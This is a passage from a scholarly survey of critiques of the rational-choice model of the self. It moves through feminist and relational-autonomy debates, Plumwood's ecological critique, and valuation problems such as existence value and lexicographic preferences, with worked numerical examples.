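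Bisin, Moro and Topa found some evidence of such effects in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, where they estimated a model of this general kind with data on teenage smoking. The school as a whole and smaller circles of friends both had strong effects, and multiple equilibria were widespread. Such estimates are difficult because teenagers who smoke may pick friends who smoke, and pupils at one school may all live near the same shop. Blume, Brock and colleagues surveyed the methods for separating these causes and judged that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge.

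Economists who use the model concede a lot to the critics. To predict what a group will do, they need to know the strength of social influence and where the group started, as well as its members' private tastes and the prices they face. They also have to count a policy's effects on people it does not directly reach. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, by Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, develops tools for this problem. Its examples include subsidies for health products and vouchers for a high-achieving school.

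They still treat each person as a separate chooser, however, who maximises her own payoff and takes the behaviour of others as given. The stable outcomes are therefore equilibria in much the same sense as the overfishing of the lake. Society changes how attractive smoking is to her, but the underlying tastes, h and J, remain exogenous, much as tastes do for Stigler and Becker. The basic version includes other people only as an average, which is the kind of stylised relationship Granovetter had objected to. Models with networks of friends partly answer his objection.

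Fixed tastes also let economists keep measuring welfare. In the third row of the table, people are better off on average where 95% choose +1 than where 10% do, because the first outcome suits both their private bias and their wish to match each other. But if years among smokers also changed how much people liked smoking in itself, h would differ between the two towns. An economist comparing them would then have to decide whose ranking to use, as with the labourer and the road.

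## Feminist critiques and relational autonomy, 1982 to 2024

Economists' models of social influence start with adults who already have tastes. Feminist writers pointed out that someone had to raise these adults, and that economists' account of the chooser left out this work and the people who do it. Feminist philosophers took up the related but older idea of autonomy as governing one's own life, which requires more than consistent preferences.

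### The separative self

Much of the economic critique goes back to a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg built a scale of moral development from interviews with boys, and its highest stages consisted of reasoning from abstract principles of justice. His colleague Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982). She compared two eleven-year-olds' answers to one of his test questions, whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford to save his wife's life. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy said no, because Heinz might go to prison and his wife might get sicker without him, and she thought the couple should talk it over and find another way to raise the money. Amy scored lower on the scale. Gilligan thought the scale missed Amy's point, which was about keeping relationships going rather than ranking rights.

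Gilligan associated Amy's way of reasoning mainly with women, but the evidence for this is thin. Martin (1993) called it inconclusive and pointed to the many women who had campaigned for equal pay and other matters of justice. In 2000 the psychologists Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the available studies and found only a small difference. They estimated that the average woman uses care reasoning more than about 61% of men do, where 50% would mean no difference.

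In *Feminist Critiques of the Separative Model of Self*, the sociologists England and Kilbourne (1990) applied a related criticism to rational choice theory. A separative self is complete without other people, and its ties to them are optional. England and Kilbourne identified four assumptions of mainstream economics: people are selfish, nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, tastes come from outside the model and do not change, and individuals are rational. They argued that all four presuppose a separative self rather than a connected one.

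England, in *The Separative Self* (1993), described the bias as androcentric, or centred on men. It could be androcentric without men actually being separative. In *Sociology, Economics, and Gender* (2009), the feminist economist Julie Nelson says she does not believe in a male or female essence, and blames a cultural habit of sorting things into masculine and feminine and ranking the masculine higher. On that reading, the critique of economics could be right even if Gilligan was wrong about women.

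### Do the four assumptions need a separative self?

Friedman and Diem (1990), in *Comments on England and Kilbourne*, agreed that a good theory should question each assumption that England and Kilbourne attributed to rational choice theory, but denied that the theory entails those assumptions or that its mistakes come from a masculine picture of the self. They said the theory assumes self-interest, which leaves room for altruism. England and Kilbourne (1990), in *Does Rational Choice Theory Assume a Separative Self?*, replied that self-interest is the formal assumption, but many models assume selfishness in practice, openly or not.

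Both sides have a point about selfishness. In *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, Heidhues and Riedel show that a person who cares about others will shop as if she did not if and only if her utility separates into a part for her own goods and a part for everyone else's. Suppose a woman's utility is u(her goods) + ½u(her neighbour's goods). In a large market, her own shopping cannot change what her neighbour has, so the second term is constant and she buys what an egoist with the same u would buy. If envy makes her enjoy her car less when her neighbour has a better one, her utility no longer separates and her purchases depend on his.

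A forecaster can therefore treat the kind woman as selfish and still predict her purchases correctly. But her purchases contain no information about the second term, so if he concludes that her neighbour's poverty does not make her worse off, he makes the mistake England and Kilbourne feared.

Utility scales are arbitrary even between two sisters who adore each other, so the ban on comparing utilities does not obviously depend on a view of the self. But England argued that empathy gives us another source of information. Someone who can imagine how another person feels can roughly translate between that person's scale and her own, as a mother does when she decides which of two children needs the last of the soup more. Economists ruled this evidence out when they accepted only choices as data. The ban thus depends on a view of what counts as evidence, and a separative picture of people makes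 that view easier to accept. The ban also has political effects, because an economist who accepts it cannot say that one group is worse off than another. Empathy can mislead, though, since a husband may sincerely but wrongly believe that his wife is happy to go without.

The assumption that people's tastes are fixed is harder to defend when people are connected, because they change one another. The economist Samuel Bowles opened a survey of how markets shape people's values with a passage from 1651 in which Thomas Hobbes asked readers to imagine men "sprung out of the earth, and suddenly (like mushrooms), come to full maturity". Feminist philosophers have often quoted the same passage because the men it describes have no mothers.

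The labour market offers some evidence on this. England and Folbre (2003), in *Gender and Economic Sociology*, reported that in 2000 just over half of American men or women would have had to change occupation to give every occupation the same mix of sexes as the workforce. If lasting tastes explained this segregation, a woman who wanted a mostly female job at one time should usually want one later. England and Folbre cited the sociologist Jerry Jacobs, who found a surprisingly weak link between earlier and later preferences and inferred that some social force keeps pushing people back towards jobs typical of their sex. An economist could answer that opportunities changed while tastes stayed the same, but then tastes would not explain why the sexes remain in different jobs.

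Rationality depends least on a separative self, since a father who consistently puts his children first satisfies the axioms as well as a miser does. Feminist criticism applies better to the older tradition that identified the self with reason and treated emotion as foreign to it. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers in that tradition associated femininity with a concern for family and friends that compromises principles. An economist who adopted this contrast between reason and emotion would overlook how feelings inform choices, but the contrast is not part of the four axioms.

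England and Kilbourne were therefore right about much of economists' practice and mostly wrong if they meant that the theory entails a separative self. England's later criticism, in *Separative and Soluble Selves* (England 2020, first published in 2003), is harder to answer. England observed that economists assume the opposite kind of self at home, which England called "soluble". They assume that families form our preferences and share their money, and that each member looks after the others with little thought of narrow self-interest. The same person is thus supposed to be self-interested at work and altruistic at home. This hides generosity at work and selfishness at home, such as a husband's using his higher pay to get his way. Nelson, in *Beyond Separative and Soluble Selves*, found the same switch in the treatment of employees, who are assumed to bargain independently until they sign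 a contract and then merely carry out the employer's decisions.

### Provisioning, care and the market

In *Rationality and Humanity*, Nelson (2005) proposed defining economics as the study of provisioning, or how societies organise themselves to sustain life and help it flourish. This would replace Lionel Robbins's definition from the 1930s, the science of choice under scarcity. Economists would then look first at whether people have what they need and who provides it, whether or not the work is paid.

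She illustrated the difference with the cost of children. Officials who set a poverty line have to decide how much more a couple with two children needs than a couple without. Economists used to answer this by looking at needs such as food and clothes. In a strict choice model, the parents chose to have the children, so the pleasure the children bring must at least make up for their cost. Suppose a couple has £300 a week and spends £120 of it on two children. A student of provisioning sees four people living on the same income as the childless couple next door. In the choice model, the couple is at least as well off as before, since otherwise they would have stayed childless. The model counts the children's hunger only through its effect on their parents' utility.

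Nelson traced this narrowing to John Stuart Mill, who in 1844 modelled political economy on geometry, starting from an arbitrary definition of man as a seeker of wealth. Mill had warned that no economist would be so absurd as to think real people were like that. In Nelson's view, later economists kept his geometric method but forgot this warning, prizing simplicity and precision in a theory and neglecting its realism and usefulness.

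The example of the children shows a failure in measuring welfare. A defender of rational choice could admit this and still use the theory to predict how parents spend their time. England and Folbre took roughly this position. They credited the economist Gary Becker with recognising housework as production, which many economic sociologists had failed to do. They also kept rational choice as "one useful lens" on behaviour, provided that economists allow for emotions, limited ability to calculate and socially shaped preferences.

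Feminist economists often distrust markets, but their criticism of the separative self does not depend on that distrust. In 1995 the economist Steven Horwitz compared their work with that of the Austrian school, the tradition of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, which sees the market as a process through which people with scattered knowledge learn from one another. *Similar or different?*, by Sielska, Sieroń and Kubisz, cites Horwitz among the writers who noticed that both schools reject the mainstream's assumptions about the rationality of people in markets. Horwitz did not share the feminists' distrust of markets, and an Austrian can reject the separative self without it. Hayek wrote in 1946 that true individualism starts from people whose whole character depends on living in society. If people are ignorant and need each other, that may be a reason to want more exchange between them.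 Whether markets also provide for those with nothing to exchange, such as infants, is a separate question, and it is central to Nelson's definition.

### Relations as causes and relations as parts

Philosophers faced a similar choice between discarding the idea of autonomy and revising it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they associated it with the self-made man who needs nobody. In 1989, the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky helped to shift the argument towards rethinking autonomy. In American constitutional thought, property had been the model of autonomy, as if people were freest when separated from others. Nedelsky wrote that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", and suggested raising children as a better model.

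In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited *Relational Autonomy*, the collection that gave the revised idea its usual name. The name covers many views, because people mean at least two things when they say that autonomy depends on relationships. On a causal view, relationships help or hinder a person in developing the abilities that make her autonomous, much as good food helps a runner become fast. On a constitutive view, social conditions are part of the definition of autonomy, as having a tenant is part of the definition of being a landlord.

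Two women could have exactly the same thoughts, skills and feelings, though one lives in a free society and the other in a society that gives her husband control of her affairs. On a causal view they are equally autonomous, although the second was lucky to develop as she did, while on a constitutive view they may differ in how autonomous they are.

Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy limits what a person can want. Procedural theories require only the right kind of reflection, so an autonomous person may want anything. On strongly substantive theories, some wants, such as a wish to be a slave, are never autonomous. Weakly substantive theories don't restrict what a person wants, but they require her to have some attitude towards herself, such as self-respect. Paul Benson supported this requirement with the example of a doctor who treats his excitable wife as if she were mad. She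 trusts him and the science he invokes, and gradually loses confidence in her own judgment. She can still reason as well as before, but she no longer regards herself as someone who can answer for what she does.

### The deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She considers her own friendships unimportant by comparison. He does not defer to her in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Nobody threatens her, and she seems content.

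On Harry Frankfurt's procedural theory, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. Andrea Westlund noticed that Hill's deferential wife passes this test easily, because she has no mixed feelings about serving. Marilyn Friedman also requires the wife to have reflected on her deference and endorsed it, though feelings can be part of that reflection. For Friedman, if the wife cares most deeply about serving her husband, she is autonomous, but less so than a woman who rejects norms of deference. Diana Meyers, another procedural theorist, distinguishes skill in single decisions from the ability to direct a whole life. For example, the wife may plan a dinner very well without ever having considered whether to marry.

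Benson at first proposed a different test, called normative competence. A free agent must be able to recognise the standards that apply to her conduct and use them to judge what she does. His example was a gifted student who spends much of her time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that they determine her worth. The deferential wife seems similar, because she can judge her housekeeping expertly but perhaps cannot apply the standard that her own interests matter. Yet Benson took the relevant standards from the people closely connected to the agent. If the wife's family all agree that a good wife defers, she is competent by their standards. Susan Wolf avoids this problem by requiring an ability to recognise objective moral reasons, but this makes autonomy look much like moral responsibility.

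In Westlund's own dialogical theory, an autonomous person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them, even if they never convince her. The wife in Hill's example almost certainly fails this test, because if someone asks why she moved, she can offer only her husband's reasons. Westlund does not object to what the wife wants. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts as autonomous only the one who is ready to take up criticism and respond to it. Critics reply that people who have thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm often defend it with great confidence.

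On Marina Oshana's socio-relational account, a person is autonomous only if she has actual power and authority over the important matters of her life. A medieval serf lacked such power and authority even if he approved of serfdom, and so does a wife whose husband runs her affairs.

Hill's description leaves open who controls the couple's money. Varying this, and the wife's readiness to explain herself, separates the theories:

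| The wife | Friedman | Benson (early view) | Westlund | Oshana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can only repeat her husband's reasons, and he controls the money | Only if deference is what she cares about on reflection | Depends on whose standards apply | No | No |
| She has weighed other ways of living and defends her deference with reasons of her own, but he controls the money | Yes, to a lower degree | Yes | Yes | No |
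| She defends her deference in the same way, has her own income and can take back any decision | Yes, to a lower degree | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |

The wife in the second row reasons as well as anyone could ask, and only Oshana denies that she is autonomous. The third woman thinks exactly as the second does and differs only in what she could do if she changed her mind. Friedman and Westlund could say that the second woman is autonomous but unfree. Oshana would answer that a woman does not govern her life if she can act on her own decisions only while she agrees with her husband.

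The Stanford Encyclopedia classes Westlund's theory as constitutive because it defines autonomy by a readiness to answer other people. But Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, excludes Westlund's theory from those she attacks, because a woman can have that readiness whether or not anyone around her treats her as an equal.

### Christman's and Khader's objections

John Christman replied to the constitutive theorists in 2004. He accepted that society forms people, including the values they care about most, but denied that autonomy must therefore be a social condition, since we can still assess it one person at a time. On the test he developed over several works, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Suppose the deferential wife learns that her mother punished her whenever she asked for something.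 Her deference is autonomous if she understands this history and still embraces the result, even if she had little choice in acquiring it, but not if the history makes her angry and she begins to doubt her deference.

Benson had already found a weakness in an earlier version of this test. Some norms are so deeply internalized that a person would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. Her upbringing shaped both her desires and the judgment she now uses to review them. Christman's test therefore counts some of the most thoroughly conditioned people as autonomous. But under a stricter test, the values of women who sincerely accept a traditional life would not count as their own, and Christman thought that ignoring those values might contradict the aims of feminism.

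Khader developed this worry into an argument about consequences. She thought intuitions could not settle the dispute, since some feminists see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy and others see the same person as an example of its loss. She asked instead what feminists need the concept of autonomy for. One use is to limit paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. If this limit protects only autonomous people, and living under oppression makes a person non-autonomous by definition, then oppressed people become legitimate targets of paternalism because others have wronged them.

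Khader supported this with Uma Narayan's example of women in a Sufi community in India who veil and live in seclusion. The women say openly that this restricts their education and movement, but they depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly because the women appear pure. An official who banned the veil to free them could leave them poorer and no more powerful. He might also reinforce the view that such women cannot judge their own interests, and he would lose the chance to learn from their resistance. Narayan would count any normal adult as autonomous if nobody literally coerced her and she had no serious impairment.

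Autonomy can also serve as an ideal of character, and Khader thought constitutive theories lead to bad advice here too. If being autonomous means living under equal conditions, a woman in unequal conditions who tries to live up to the ideal may have to give up the protection she gets by complying.

A follower of Oshana could reply that a lack of autonomy does not by itself permit interference. If a husband's control deprives his wife of power over her life, an official who overrules her does the same. On Oshana's definition, the official could make her more autonomous only by giving her more control over her life, for example through an income or a right to leave. This seems to me a good answer for policy, but it has a drawback.

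It means that Khader cannot appeal to autonomy to explain why we should respect the wife's refusal of help, and we would need some other reason.

### Counting the wife's preferences

Most of these philosophers revised the concept of autonomy instead of abandoning it, because they needed it to explain what is wrong with the deferential wife's situation. They cannot use decision theory to explain this, because a preference ranking she adopts from her husband is as consistent as his. Her deference also poses no difficulty for an economist predicting where the couple will live, provided he knows about it.

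An economist who measures a couple's welfare by their actual preferences can misjudge it if the wife has adopted her husband's values. Suppose we can put both spouses on one scale, and the husband values moving to a new city at 10 and staying at 4. Judged by her friendships and her love of where they live now, moving is worth 2 to the wife and staying is worth 9. Staying is then better for the couple, by 13 to 12. But if the economist counts the preferences she has adopted, moving wins by 20 to 8, because he has counted the husband's preferences twice and ignored the wife's attachment to her friends and home.

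To use the 2 and the 9 instead, the economist must set aside what the wife says she wants, and he needs a theory of autonomy to justify doing so. Friedman's theory might not justify it if the wife has reflected and still wants to defer. Westlund's might, but Khader would ask what else he means to decide on her behalf. He may also be unable to find the numbers, because the wife in Hill's example tends not to form interests of her own and so may have no second ranking for him to recover.

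## Dependence on nature as an objection, 1972 to 2022

The deferential wife depends on her husband, and both depend on soil, water and a tolerable climate. From about 1970, ecological thinkers cited this dependence on nature as an objection to the idea of people as separate choosers.

In his 1970 lecture *Form, Substance, and Difference*, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that the unit of survival is "a flexible organism-in-its-environment". Darwin's followers had taken it to be the individual, the family line or some other group within one species. Bateson objected that an organism that considers only its own survival ruins its environment and so destroys itself. He thought the mind, too, extends into the environment, because the information a person acts on travels in a circuit through her surroundings and back.

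This advice is sound, but it is doubtful as a correction of Darwin. If ten animals share a pasture, one that overgrazes may leave more offspring than the others, while all ten suffer from the damage. Natural selection can then favour a habit that ruins the pasture, just as self-interest ruined the lake with five users.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss went further in 1973, in the article that gave deep ecology its name. He rejected the picture of people in an environment and described organisms as knots in a net of "intrinsic" relations. A relation between two things is intrinsic if they would no longer be the same things without it. Some feminists later took a similar constitutive view of autonomy, but Næss's view extends to rivers and forests. A causal view would be enough to show that people need rivers, but Næss's view also implies that a person who loses her river is no longer quite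 the same person.

### Plumwood's argument

The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood connected these ideas with the feminist critique of the separative self. She developed her argument in an article of 1991 and in two books, published in 1993 and 2002. Plumwood, in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature*, the first of the two, describes a "master" who relies on slaves, women or land and denies that he does. The rational egoist of economic theory is, for her, a recent version of this figure. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

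1. The rational egoist has ends that make no essential reference to anyone else's good. Other people and nature matter to him only as means.
2. He defines himself by contrast with whatever serves him, and plays down what he has in common with it. Plumwood calls this hyperseparation, as opposed to the ordinary fact of being distinct.
3. He still depends on what serves him. Since admitting this would threaten his position, he treats its contribution as mere background.
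4. People do not keep watch on what they treat as background. The market, Plumwood writes, notices nature "only when it threatens to fail to perform as required".
5. Ecosystems can suffer lasting damage before they visibly fail. (Plumwood does not list this as a premise, but the conclusion depends on it.)
6. The rational egoist will therefore tend to destroy the conditions of his own life while believing that he acts rationally.

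The third premise is the most doubtful. Plumwood supports it with the history of philosophy, from Aristotle's defence of slavery to Descartes's view of animals, and with writers on colonialism such as Albert Memmi. This material shows that powerful people have often belittled those they relied on, but not that anyone with self-contained ends must do so. A selfish farmer, for example, may watch his soil closely because his income depends on it.

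But even a well-informed egoist can destroy a resource, for a reason that Plumwood also discusses. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the sole owner of an animal population may earn the most by killing all of it, even if he counts the damage correctly and has no competitors. Suppose a stock of whales could be sold for £1 million today, or could yield a catch worth £50,000 a year forever. If investments earn 10% a year, the owner who sells every whale and invests the proceeds gets £100,000 a year. Extinction is therefore more profitable unless the last whales are expensive to catch.

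This owner considers the whales, but he treats them as interchangeable with anything else that brings in the same income, which Plumwood identifies as a mark of the egoist's relation to others. He also takes the 10% interest as given. One owner can safely do that, but if the owners of all forests, fisheries and soils reasoned in the same way, the economy that pays the interest would lose much of what it depends on. Plumwood's charge that the egoist treats nature as background is much more convincing when applied to all these owners together.

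### Neither egoism nor merger

If the trouble comes from separating people from nature, one remedy is to deny that they are separate. The rainforest campaigner John Seed said that he was part of the rainforest and was protecting himself. Plumwood rejected this remedy as firmly as she rejected egoism. She found three versions of it among deep ecologists, who she thought slid from one to another.

In the first, no real boundary exists between the self and the rest of the world. Plumwood replied that this would be true whatever people did, so if Seed is one with the forest, he is equally one with the bulldozer. Unity also doesn't determine whose needs come first, since a person who believes that he and the forest are the same may mistake his own needs for the forest's.

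In the second version, the self grows to include everything a person cares about, so defending a tiger becomes self-defence. Plumwood saw this as egoism on a larger scale, because it still assumes that people act only for themselves and protects the tiger only as part of somebody. A decision theorist might add that a single agent may trade one part of herself against another. If the forest is part of her, felling it seems to wrong nobody, just as cutting her hair wrongs nobody.

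The third version, which Plumwood attributed to Warwick Fox, asks people to overcome the personal self and identify impartially with the whole cosmos. She objected that many people defend nature because they are attached to a particular place, as many indigenous peoples are to their land. Fox treated such attachments as suspect. Plumwood criticized Næss less harshly, whose later writings she thought used "identification" to mean something closer to empathy.

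Plumwood's own alternative is a self whose ends include the good of others who remain distinct from it. A mother who wants her sick child to recover wants it for the child's sake, not as a replaceable means to her own happiness. She also has to know that the child is someone else, or she could not tell its needs from hers. Plumwood thought people could stand in this relation to animals, forests and rivers, which she thought had directions of their own. The idea that something has its own direction is easier to accept for a snake than for a glaciated valley, another of her examples. But much of her case against egoism holds even if valleys have no ends, because a person can still care about a valley for its own sake.

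### Plumwood's ecological rationality

Plumwood, who did not want to give up reason, blames ecological crises in *Environmental Culture* (2002) on a "lack of fit" between societies and the ecological realities they live in. She uses "ecological rationality" to mean a culture's ability to notice and correct such a misfit. (Psychologists use the same phrase for the fit between a decision rule and the setting where someone uses it.) Ecological rationality in Plumwood's sense belongs to institutions at least as much as to individuals, and it may be missing even where every individual reasons well.

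In *Rationalité et crise écologique* (2024), a review of the French translation, Savard-Laroche highlights Plumwood's claim that all the conditions for failure are in place when the most influential people live far from the harm they cause and nobody takes account of those most exposed to it. One of Plumwood's cases is the collapse of the Canadian cod fishery. Drawing on Raymond Rogers, she argued that marine scientists had helped to maximise the catch and made it look respectable by announcing prudent limits that nobody was in a position to set.

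Economists would treat such damage as an externality and tax it. If a mill earns £100,000 a year by polluting a river and does £150,000 of harm downstream, a tax of £150,000 would make the owner stop. Plumwood's point is about the earlier step of finding out how large the harm is. If officials hear mainly from the mill, they may put the harm at £60,000, and the owner will pay the tax and keep polluting. The economist's remedy is right in principle, but it works only in a society that already has some of what Plumwood meant by ecological rationality.

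The American economist Richard Norgaard doubted that anyone could hold preferences fixed while calculating such taxes. In articles of the 1980s and in *Development Betrayed* (1994), he described values, knowledge, organisation, technology and the environment as coevolving, meaning that each affects which variants of the others survive. In one of his examples, pesticides kill susceptible insects and leave resistant ones to breed, so farmers need new chemicals. An industry grows up to supply them, governments set up agencies to regulate it, and farmers and shoppers get used to the crops and prices that spraying makes possible. An economist who judges this system by their preference for cheap, unblemished fruit is then relying on a preference that the system partly produced. Norgaard's account fits many histories but gives no equations for predicting the next one, and an economist advising on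 a pesticide this year may reasonably treat tastes as fixed for that long.

### Nature as an argument of the utility function

Economists can answer the ecological critics much as they answered Sen on commitment, by letting a person's utility depend on the state of a wetland as well as her money. In 1967 John Krutilla pointed out that people value wild places they never expect to visit. Economists call this existence value, and they try to measure it by asking people what they would pay.

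The best-known attempt followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, had 1,043 Americans interviewed in person about a programme of escort ships to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. Interviewers asked each respondent whether they would vote for the programme if it meant a single extra tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, then asked again at a higher price after a yes or a lower one after a no. About two-thirds of those first asked about $10 said yes to it, as did about a third of those first asked about $120. From both answers, the researchers estimated a median willingness to pay of about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion for the country. Most of these people would never see Prince William Sound, so the model can represent people who care about distant nature.

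Some philosophers defended a version of the economist's reply, arguing that values depend on people's preferences, and preferences on people's interests, so nature can matter only as it serves human interests. Plumwood answered that "interests" has two meanings. If a person's interests are whatever she prefers, the argument is sound but trivial, since she may prefer that seals live. If her interests are what benefits her, it is false that her preferences depend on them. A careful economist can agree, because a utility function represents interests only in the first sense.

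The Australian philosopher Freya Mathews (1995), in *Community and the Ecological Self*, raised a problem for liberal democracy that remains unresolved and also applies to existence value. When a person cares about a forest for its own sake, the liberal state counts her concern as one of her interests and gives it weight out of respect for her, not for the forest. Suppose logging a forest is worth £80,000 to the people who would work there. If 300 others would each pay £100 to save it, the total is £30,000 and the forest is logged. If 1,000 would, the total is £100,000 and the forest is saved. The outcome changes because more people value the forest, although the forest itself is the same.

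Mathews accepted that a liberal could tell nature's defenders to persuade more people. She thought they would usually fail, because a "psychological" wish to protect nature seems minor compared with a job, and because competitive societies do not raise people to feel for others. She thought small face-to-face communities were necessary for wider empathy, though not sufficient. The link between such communities and empathy is open to question, since many conservationists grew up in large cities and many villagers drain their marshes.

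### A wetland that is not for sale

Suppose a woman would not accept any sum of money for the loss of a wetland. Economists call her preferences lexicographic if she ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. She compares the wetland first, and considers money only when the wetland is the same in both outcomes.

Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent such an ordering when both goods vary continuously. Let w be the area of wetland and m the amount of money, and suppose a function U(w, m) represented the ordering.

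- For any area w, she prefers having £1 to having nothing, so U(w, 1) is greater than U(w, 0) and there is a gap between them.
- She prefers any larger area with no money to w with £1. The gap for the larger area therefore lies entirely above the gap for w, and no two gaps overlap.
- Every gap contains at least one fraction. We could then match each possible area with a fraction of its own.
- This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

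The result is narrower than critics of economics sometimes suggest. If there is just one wetland, which either survives (w = 1) or does not (w = 0), the function U = w + m/(1 + m) represents her ranking, where m is the amount of money she has. The second term never reaches 1, so she can have a utility function even though no amount of money makes up for losing the wetland.

Risk causes more trouble, because the continuity axiom requires some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. If she puts the wetland strictly first, she ranks the wetland with £100 best, the wetland with nothing second, and £100 without the wetland worst. Any gamble that risks the wetland, even at one in a billion, is then worse for her than keeping it with nothing. No gamble matches the middle outcome, so she violates the axiom even with a single wetland.

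Another woman could refuse every price without being so extreme. Suppose the wetland is worth 10 to her and all the money in the world is worth at most 4. She will never sell, but she will accept a gain worth 1 if it brings less than a 10% chance of losing the wetland, because the expected loss is then below 1. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms. To tell her apart from the first woman, we would have to ask about both prices and small risks.

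Refusals in surveys are often hard to interpret. In the *Exxon Valdez* survey, about a third of those first asked for $10 voted no, and some respondents objected that the oil company should pay, not the public. Such protest votes do not show that the coast was worth nothing to them. Researchers also cannot detect a refusal to sell by asking what people would pay, because nobody can pay more than they have. They have to ask what people would accept. In the early 1970s, Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown surveyed duck hunters in the western United States, who on average would have paid $247 to keep their hunting on the marshes and demanded $1,044 to give it up. Such averages can include only people who name a sum. Clive Spash and Nick Hanley, who questioned students and members of the public about biodiversity in the 1990s, reported that a significant share would not trade it for other goods at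 all.

A refusal to name a price may have at least four causes:

| Why she refuses | Would a large enough sum persuade her? | Would she accept a tiny risk to the wetland for a useful gain? |
|---|---|---|
| She objects to the question, or to who would pay | Perhaps, if someone put it differently | Perhaps |
| Her price is higher than any sum the survey offered | Yes | Yes |
| She thinks no amount of money could replace the wetland | No | Yes |
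| She puts the wetland strictly first | No | No |

The last row probably describes few people. A woman who really put wetlands first would give up her last pound for another square metre of marsh. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who called certain values absolute often compromised on them when the harm was small or unlikely. This is evidence against only the last row, so it doesn't undermine the third, which comes closest to what Plumwood meant by calling nature irreplaceable.

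The third row is also enough to undermine a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose that 90 of 100 villagers would accept £50 each for the loss of a marsh and ten name no sum. An economist who takes this to mean that no sum would be enough for the ten finds that no project could compensate the village. If he discards their answers as protests and scales up the rest, he gets £5,000, which assigns each of the ten the £50 their neighbours accepted. Neither result follows from the preferences of all 100. He needs a rule for weighing people who will sell against people who won't, and consumer sovereignty does not provide one.

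### Relational values

Some ecologists and social scientists thought the surveys used the wrong question. In *Why Protect Nature?* (2016), Kai Chan and colleagues argued that few people make decisions about nature based only on what it does for them (its instrumental value) or what it is worth in itself (its intrinsic value). People also consider what is appropriate to their relationship with a place. Chan and colleagues call the preferences, principles and virtues that go with such relationships relational values. A fisherman who turns down a better-paid job inland may be thinking of his duty to look after a lake that his family has always fished.

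Chan's article was a statement of principle, but his group soon tested whether other people share such values. Sarah Klain and colleagues (2017) asked an online sample of Americans, and tourists and farmers in Costa Rica, whether they agreed with statements about kinship with nature and responsibility for it. Large majorities did, and their answers did not simply track a standard scale of environmental attitudes. This suggests that people other than philosophers hold these values. However, respondents could agree without giving up any income for the sake of a relationship.

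The largest review is the 2022 Values Assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that advises states on biodiversity. Its 82 experts drew on more than 13,000 references and found over 50 methods of valuing nature. About three-quarters of the valuation studies they examined dealt with instrumental values and about 6% with relational ones. Fewer than 5% reported that anyone had used the results in a decision. Because these figures describe what researchers chose to study, they show that governments have little evidence about relational values but do not measure how much those values matter to people.

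An economist could put the fisherman's duty into his utility function, as he could with Sen's promise-keeper. He could even treat "fishing this lake as my father did" as a separate consequence, as Savage did with the picnic and the tennis racket. The fisherman's choice then looks rational, but the economist can no longer treat a stocked pond elsewhere as a substitute for the lake. Officials often rely on this kind of substitution to justify draining a wetland when the developer promises to build another.

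### The fleet and the stock

The ecological critics most strongly challenge the third of the four claims that make up rational autonomy, that the agent stands apart from its world. Savage's theory includes a version of this claim, that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. Suppose a fishing fleet can take 50 or 100 tonnes a year for ten years, and the stock either holds or collapses after the first year. If the stock holds, the fleet gets 1,000 tonnes in total by taking 100 a year and 500 by taking 50. If it collapses, the fleet gets only the first year's catch, 100 or 50 tonnes. The larger catch is better in both states, so by the sure-thing principle the fleet should take it.

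The reasoning is valid and the advice may be disastrous, because the larger catch may be what makes the stock collapse. A decision theorist would correct the states instead of giving up the theory. Let a robust stock survive either catch and a fragile one survive only the smaller:

| Catch per year | Ten-year total if the stock is robust | Ten-year total if it is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 500 | 500 |
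| 100 tonnes | 1,000 | 100 |

If the chance that the stock is robust is 30%, the larger catch yields 370 tonnes on average and the smaller one 500. The fleet now does better by taking the smaller catch, though its aims are just as selfish. In this case, treating nature as background is a mistake in setting up the problem, which Savage's postulates neither cause nor prevent.

Norgaard's account of coevolution counts against the claim that preferences are given, at least over decades. The claim that interests are separate remains largely correct as a description, since Plumwood herself insisted that people and forests have distinct and sometimes opposed needs, although she denied that a person's ends must therefore be self-contained. The authority of preferences faces two objections. Mathews would not let the fate of a forest depend on how many people happen to like it, and an economist cannot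 add the preferences of the villagers who refuse to name a price to those of their neighbours without overriding somebody's.

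## Experiments on what institutions contribute to choice, 1956 to 2006

Managers who reason correctly can still ruin a fishery if their description of the sea is wrong, and a creature that hardly reasons can do well because its surroundings suit its habits. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone with ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which option ranks highest. Simon doubted that real people were like this. He thought they "satisfice", or stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory.

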